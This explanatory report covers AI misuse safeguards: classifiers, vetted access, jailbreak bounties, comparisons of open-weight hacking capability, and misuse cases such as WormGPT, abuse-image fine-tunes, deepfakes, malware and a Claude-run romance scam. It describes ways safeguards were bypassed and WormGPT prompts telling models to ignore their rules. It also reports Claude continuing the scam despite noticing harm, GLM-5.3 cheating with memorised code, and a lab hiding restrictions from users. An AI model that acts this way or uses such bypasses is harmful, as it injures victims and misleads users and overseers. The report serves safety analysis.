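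The clearest improvement is in how much computing the system adds. If the older system added about as much as Sharma and colleagues measured, the final one adds less than 1%, though the two papers used different models. The refusal rate was 0.05% for the final system and 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the older one, a smaller drop than the one they present from the earlier paper's 0.38%.

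There is only weak evidence that the final system is harder to beat. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. If the two systems were equally easy to bypass and the attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. But one person pursuing one idea makes many related attempts, so the uncertainty is larger. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

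None of these tests involved a customer who had retrained the model. A separate classifier should still work, because retraining the model leaves the classifier unchanged. The probe is less certain to work, since it reads internal activity that retraining can alter. A company that offers fine-tuning would have to retest the probe on customers' tuned copies.

### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic applied its filters much more broadly when it released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers covering hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, and gave a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies Claude Mythos 5, which had the hacking safeguards lifted. When a classifier flags a Fable user's request, a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at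 launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gets around control of the weights. A company that collects enough answers from a hosted model can fine-tune its own model on them and then publish that model without safeguards. Anthropic has tried to make this harder with each release.

Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups. It wants the classifiers to block everything it prohibits outright, such as ransomware, and also high-risk professional work such as penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a client's systems to find weak points. It wants them to allow plainly benign work, such as debugging. Low-risk security work falls between these groups, and the classifiers deliberately block much of it as what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who fools the classifier slightly gets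 help with a task in this margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. The classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware.

Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. According to Anthropic, however, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing period. Hours of testing are therefore a rough measure of a safeguard's strength, because results depend so much on who does the testing.

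Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Detection requires records, so at launch it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

Anthropic withdrew the model three days after the launch. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks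 the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The episode is much better evidence that a platform can control a model than that it can prevent misuse. The 99% figure applies to a single technique that Anthropic already knew about. When the company tried the exploit task on other models, all of them, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, produced the same code, so the bypass had provided little that other models didn't. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

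Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that helps a model find a famous flaw called Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores 0 now that every scanner detects it. By this measure, filters on a hosted model also protect less as open-weight models catch up with it.

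### Vetted customers

A filter often can't tell a defender from an attacker because both may send the same request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar problem in science, where researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. One way around this is vetted access, in which the company checks who a customer is and then loosens the safeguards for them.

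OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with filters that refused less often but still blocked requests for help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive.

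Its successor is GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often several versions completed requests for advanced hacking work on the company's own test.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters removed for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

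Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol's own refusal training stopped nearly all of them. OpenAI itself then used further training for the opposite end, to make Sol refuse less. It keeps criminals from benefiting by controlling who can use the retrained model. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a thief stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber, most of its refusals on hacking would already be gone.

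OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires legal attestations, restricts what they may use the model for and monitors their accounts. It said it would require hardware security keys on individual accounts from September 1, 2026, which makes a stolen password less useful. When it launched the model, OpenAI had not yet published a system card, a developer's report on its safety tests. Its announcement gives no figures on how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users abuse their access, so it is hard to say how well the vetting works.

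Companies can't rely on the model to vet users' claims of authorisation, so somebody has to check them before the conversation starts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the next version of Mythos, accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

Defenders seem to gain something from the arrangement. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which it reported to Google, and more than 400 in the core of a widely used operating system. But despite its extra training, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to shorter and less detailed reports.

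Anthropic has widened its own programme more slowly. When it released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations in security and biomedical research to apply through two expanded verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What legitimate users give up

These controls have hindered biologists the most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with good reasons to ask. It had seen models of this class outperform specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although nobody had trained them for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

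In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mostly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme for vetted life scientists, but other researchers in biology and chemistry have to use its Opus models.

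Part of the problem is how broad the filters are. Cunningham and colleagues' system screened only for help with weapons of mass destruction and refused 0.05% of requests. Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology and much of computer security, and intervened in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that broader filters are much more of a nuisance.

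The classifier that Anthropic trained during the June suspension also caused trouble for programmers, flagging more harmless coding and debugging than the one it replaced. The company then loosened its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. At most, the rest comes from the classifier getting better at telling attackers from defenders.

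*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. That may well be true, but Anthropic gains customers when it blocks fewer requests, so an outside test would be better evidence than its assurance.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy somewhat, and Anthropic has already scaled back monitoring for some customers. It let eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 without any retention of their data while it prepared a new system. Under that system, customers will keep the records in their own cloud storage, and by default their own staff will do any human review. This suits a bank with confidential files, but if a customer misuses the model, its own staff will be reviewing the evidence, and Anthropic will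 have to rely on automated detection.

Users of a hosted model can't inspect its weights or filters, so they may not know a safeguard exists unless the owner discloses it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the restriction visible.

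## Counts and tests of openly available models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer at once because it controlled the weights. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw it this way, and other people can retrain the model and share the result. Counts of modified models on hosting sites give a rough idea of how common this has become, and government institutes and security firms have tested how good the original models are at hacking.

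### Thousands of models without safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, Stokel-Walker reported in the publication Transformer. The figure is rough because uploaders choose the tags. It leaves out stripped models that nobody tagged and includes tagged models whose safeguards still partly work. Uploaders can also post one model several times in different sizes or compressed formats, so the number of distinct models is probably far lower.

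Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that never refuses may have been made for another purpose, such as writing violent fiction. The rule therefore depends on the model's purpose, and the site's main evidence of that is the uploader's description.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a model whose creator had explicitly marketed it for offensive hacking. Another model by the same creator, advertised as having no safeguards, stayed up. Users must accept conditions before downloading it, and the creator claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. If Hugging Face removed the first model because of its marketing, a creator could avoid removal by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

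But Hugging Face doesn't seem to apply even that test consistently. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that their creators still advertised for offensive hacking. The creators of one claimed to have tested whether it could produce working ransomware. The company didn't respond to questions about why it had removed one such model and left others. Transformer had already reported in June that the site was hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes.

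Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from giving everyone ready-made versions. Stricter takedowns of those versions would mostly affect people who can't remove the safeguards themselves, who are also the people least able to do much with a model's help.

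### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already has, so the danger depends mostly on how capable the original model was. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open-weight and hosted models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same tests as older hosted models.

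The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test used simulated networks. In the main one, which imitates a company's network of about 20 machines, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

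| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest hosted models on the short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on the simulated company network | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per reliably solved task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost of one full run on the network | $46, against about $85 for either Opus model | $1.19, against about $85 for either Opus model |

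AISI's headline estimate is that the best open-weight model lags the best hosted models by four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's results on short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from its runs on the network. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best hosted models even when it was new, so the estimate doesn't apply to open-weight models in general. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

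The low prices of open-weight models matter because an attacker can keep trying. One run with Opus costs as much as about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although each DeepSeek run gets less far. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the actual costs may differ.

The tests have several limits, most of which AISI points out. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real company would be harder to attack. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalled halfway through an attack, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the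 open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They tested only hacking, so the lag could be quite different in biology or persuasion.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its hacking skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But models' hacking skills were improving so fast that a few months made a big difference. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Two models released before it scored higher, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Claude Mythos Preview at 57%.

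### The time that hosted safeguards can buy

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on June 16. In between, an attacker who wanted help from a model at that level had to get past Anthropic's safeguards. After June 16 the attacker could download GLM-5.2 instead, and it no longer mattered how good Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4.6 were. For anyone able to run an open-weight model, then, the lag is the longest that safeguards on hosted models can withhold an ability:

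time bought ≤ (date an open-weight model has the ability) − (date a hosted model has it)

A better filter on the hosted model can reach this limit but can't raise it. The safeguards are still somewhat useful afterwards against people who can't or won't run their own model. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, though an attacker can rent the hardware.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. To use this time, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A vulnerability remains a risk until someone fixes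 it and users install the fix, so the number found overstates how much of the work is done.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk, and should focus less on mandatory guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private-sector systems. The lag supports preparing for that world. It doesn't show that guardrails are a waste, because securing systems takes time and guardrails on hosted models are one way to gain that time.

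AISI avoids forecasting the lag between open-weight and hosted models. Its comparison showed open-weight models catching up with hosted models from February, which predate the large jump in hacking skills that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The next major Chinese release gave an early indication of whether open-weight models would match that jump too.

### GLM-5.3

In mid-August 2026 Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen the safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had trained the model in these skills by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known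 vulnerabilities, which was higher than the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 came third on ExploitBench, behind those two.

During the delay, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners. It also said it had added several protections, which *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people would use or modify GLM-5.3 after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under an MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

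A researcher at Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia has written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't neutral, but the precedent seems real. The two-week delay was short compared with a lag of four to seven months, and gave defenders perhaps a tenth more time.

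Like Z.ai, the Chinese company Moonshot AI let people use a model before publishing the weights. It released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on hacking tests that the British and American institutes ran together while the weights were still unpublished. A gap like this is useful because a developer who learns of a problem can still decide not to publish the weights.

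CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, after the weights had been released, and found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they say it can also help defenders. In other tests that Stokel-Walker describes, GLM-5.3 wrote working attack code for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and a version without its safety restrictions complied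 with every harmful request.

Anthropic sells a hosted model that competes with GLM-5.3, so it benefits commercially from a finding that the free alternative is unsafe. It also chose the attacks. Claude's perfect result covers only those simple techniques, and AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in brief testing. But researchers outside Anthropic found much the same about GLM's safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a security firm, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents, and the model refused none of them.

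CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2 helps explain why a figure for bypassed safeguards can be misleading. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an exploit step by step, so an attacker who presents the work as a technical problem has no safeguard to bypass. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

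All these tests used the released weights with their refusal training intact, except Anthropic's separate test of a version with refusals removed. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. OpenAI had used further training to cut its own gpt-oss model's refusals to almost nothing, so better refusal training in GLM-5.3 would not have stopped a skilled attacker for long.

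GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's thirteen attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open-weight model, but it still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular first saw hosted models start to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Open-weight models may therefore lag hosted ones by a little longer on long attacks than on short tasks, which AISI also found.

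Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change much easier to notice. It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when told not to. Its scores on well-known software may therefore overstate its performance on a company's private code. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had seen hosted models use memorised code too, so this affects the comparison between GLM-5.3 and hosted models less than it affects the absolute scores.

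### The case for open and unrestricted models

AISI lists benefits of open-weight models alongside the risks. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. Nobody else can change or retire that copy while the organisation depends on it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

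In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weights model to investigate a break-in by AI agents running on OpenAI's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), analysing the logs with a model meant sending it a lot of real attack code. The safeguards on commercial hosted models misclassified these requests as an attacker's and blocked them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run inside its own network so that the stolen credentials and attack data stayed there.

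Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the case is still a strong argument against relying only on hosted ones. Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, and might have done so if the company had already been approved, but a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval. Hugging Face used the model as Z.ai had published it, so the case supports open weights and safeguards that let defenders work more strongly than it supports removing safeguards altogether.

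The privacy argument has the same limit, since a private model can still refuse to help with ransomware. The argument for unrestricted models rests more on user choice. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards calls the safeguards "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". This view is close to the libertarian case that Ball and Hackemann describe. It is stronger against refusals on political topics than against refusals to help with fraud.

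That developer also says that most demand for these models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the controversy. This claim would be hard to check, because people don't have to give an honest reason for downloading a file. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that benefits like this outweigh the risks, given that nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, wants a compromise that lets people customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

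In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) makes the broadest case for access. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Defenders also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation without it. Saxe therefore wants companies to make the strongest hacking capabilities of hosted models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Saxe also wants American companies to publish more open-weight models. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) similarly worry that new rules in Washington could ban open models, deliberately or by accident.

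Saxe grants that removing safety training and adding specialist training can make an open-weight model more useful to an attacker than a hosted one. Saxe's argument therefore depends on defenders using AI faster than attackers do. A large software company may well do so, but a small hospital running ten-year-old equipment probably won't, even if attackers and defenders have the same model. Saxe also expects serious attackers to avoid hosted models because the companies that run them monitor their customers. If so, safeguards on hosted models mostly push those attackers towards open-weight ones.

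### From models to harm

A count of models is a poor guide to harm because someone still has to download a model, want to hurt someone, get help that they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and carry out the attack. Thousands of models that hobbyists use for fiction could do less harm than one model used by a competent ransomware gang. Capability tests don't measure most of these steps either.

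In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, security consultant Jason Baker describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. If they run the model themselves, no company can stop them by closing their accounts. But Baker also says that many of the AI-made exploits researchers have found in real use aren't very good, and that most criminals don't yet have the skill to use AI to attack on a much larger scale.

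In a test closer to a real attack, researchers at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, without the visitor clicking on anything. The flaw is serious, but Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding the exploit is one of several steps and that an attacker would still have to get victims to the site.

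A few weeks before October 30, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed, along with more reports of hacks. By October 30, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and had come to think that "fine" understated a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

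Monthly counts of reported break-ins and disclosed flaws are weak evidence of whether open-weight models are increasing attacks. Break-ins can take months to discover, so a lack of public evidence after a few weeks is weak reassurance. Disclosures can rise without a rise in attacks, because defenders now use AI models to find and report large numbers of flaws. Even a real rise in attacks wouldn't show whether open-weight models were responsible. Investigators would have to trace individual attacks to the models used, and when an attacker runs a model privately, no company has a log for them to check.

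## Reported misuse by individuals and criminal groups

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can examine suspicious conversations on their own servers, and they publish some of what they find. When someone misuses an open-weight model on a private machine, the public usually hears about it from a victim, the police or a researcher, if at all. The known cases come from very different sources, so they can't simply be added up and compared.

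### GPT-4chan

In an early and unusually well-documented case, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned an open-weight model in 2022 on posts from 4chan's /pol/, a message board notorious for racism, and made a video about it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he started from GPT-J and used about 134.5 million posts. Bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, then posted on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. According to The Gradient, they made more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. The high volume soon exposed them as bots.

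Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the site restricted access (Fortune, 2022). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Kilcher considered it a harmless prank and asked critics for a concrete example of harm. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with building and testing such a model. Oakden-Rayner's main concern was that anyone could use it, according to comments in the AI Incident Database.

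Kilcher changed GPT-J's weights by fine-tuning it, but the model had no refusal training to undo. Its developers had only pretrained it, so it could already imitate hateful posts, and fine-tuning made it do so nearly all the time. The only safeguard was the hosting site's ability to restrict downloads, which it used after people had already downloaded copies.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on a hacking forum as a ChatGPT without limits. The seller said it was GPT-J with further training on material about malicious software. SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice and found the result alarmingly persuasive. The seller kept the training data secret, so the claim of further training rests on the word of someone with a commercial interest in it. The service closed that August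 after attracting press attention, with no platform safeguard involved.

Other sellers kept using the name WormGPT. In June 2025 Cato Networks, another security firm, examined two newer chatbots with that name and extracted their hidden instructions. One was Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore its usual rules. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with similar instructions. Cato did not rule out that the chatbot's makers had also fine-tuned it.

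A buyer can't easily tell these products apart, but only the one that resells Grok depends on an account that a model company can close.

Some resellers don't claim to have changed the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic linked the account to a group of fake accounts it had already banned. Customers of a service like this get an ordinary hosted model, including its refusals, and pay to hide their identities from Anthropic.

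### Sexual images of children

The evidence that people retrain open-weight models to make sexual images is much better than the evidence for criminal chatbots. Much of it comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation with legal permission to view child sexual abuse images so that it can get them removed. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025. Some imitated identified abuse victims, and others imitated child actors or young athletes. The foundation has also found free models trained on images of the childhood abuse of a woman now in her twenties. Anyone who downloads one can make new images of her as a child, and she cannot stop them.

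The foundation says these offenders prefer open-weight models because the models can run on a private computer with no moderation. It has seen offenders warn one another against hosted models such as Grok, since the company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums ban members who use hosted models. This is some of the best evidence that monitoring deters people, but here it mostly seems to steer them to open-weight models.

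*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. If the second half of the year matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 2.8 times the 2025 total. The foundation's more familiar figure for 2025, 8,029, isn't comparable with these image counts because it includes 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024.

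These figures cover what analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. They also don't separate images made with fine-tuned models from those made with ordinary ones. The foundation thinks it sees only part of the problem, because offenders keep models offline and exchange them over encrypted networks.

Reports from victims are consistent with this. Children in the UK made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software.

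### Sexual images of adults

Tools for making fake sexual images of adults are easier to find, because people post many of them on ordinary websites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) studied model variants on Hugging Face and a similar site, Civitai, and found more than 34,000 intended to depict identifiable people.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who had posted more than a dozen tools explicitly meant for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Each tool is a small file that fine-tunes an image model to depict one person. All of them broke Hugging Face's rules, which forbid sexual content made without consent. The site had removed some similar tools after journalists reported on them in 2025, but many others remained, and most of the users Transformer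 had identified earlier still had accounts.

Removing a model from one site also doesn't stop people from posting it on another. 404 Media found models of real people on Hugging Face that Civitai had deleted. A group of archivists had uploaded copies after the deletion and set up a separate website to index them.

Hugging Face stores files, but its Spaces feature also lets visitors use a model in their browser, with no download or technical skill. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the technology watchdog AI Forensics, tested highly ranked Spaces for editing images, using an AI-generated picture of a woman to minimise harm. Seven of the nine Spaces tested readily undressed her, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

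AI Forensics also monitored visitors' requests and found that 73% were sexual and that 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person (about 61% of all requests). It put the share that targeted a minor at 6.7%. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

The visitors used the models through a website and didn't have to retrain anything. Although the models may have had open weights, the website could have filtered requests or images. It didn't use that safeguard, so the case is little evidence of how well the safeguard would have worked.

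Hosted models can fail in the same way. In December 2025, people on X used Grok to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls, using only written requests. Because the images were public, journalists and the women in them noticed quickly, and xAI restricted the feature the following month. Abusers on the dark web avoided Grok because they feared surveillance, but many ordinary X users evidently didn't care who saw their requests.

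Some governments have started to regulate the tools as well as the images. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Britain has made it a crime to adapt or distribute a model designed to make child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation found no US federal law that explicitly does the same. The European Union has approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban is due to take effect on December 2, 2026, and the part about safeguards seems aimed at the kind of website that AI Forensics tested. Neither law makes it much easier to find a model stored on a personal computer.

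### Malware, extortion and fake romance

OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to write and improve Windows malware, then spread it inside a fake copy of a gaming tool. OpenAI banned the accounts. Samples of the malware had already reached public collections, but the company saw no sign that it had spread widely. That October, OpenAI concluded that criminals were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods.

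Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that a sophisticated attack is no longer a sign of a sophisticated attacker, because AI now does so much of the work. The report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. After breaking into a software company, one of them took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

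In another intrusion, the group stole a credential that let the victim's software use an AI model, and one member used such a credential for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting customers doesn't help much against this, since the account belongs to a legitimate business that would pass every check. The AI company has to notice that the account is being used for attacks. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity and shared its findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

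A fraud case in the same report shows that a model may need little information about a crime to assist it. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and it charged users to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people for tasks such as live video calls, roughly one for every three AI personas.

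Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Claude could not see the charges or the deception from inside a conversation. In a few cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including harm to people who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but continued. Anthropic banned the accounts, informed Apple and Google, and told other AI companies whose models the studio had used for images and suggested replies.

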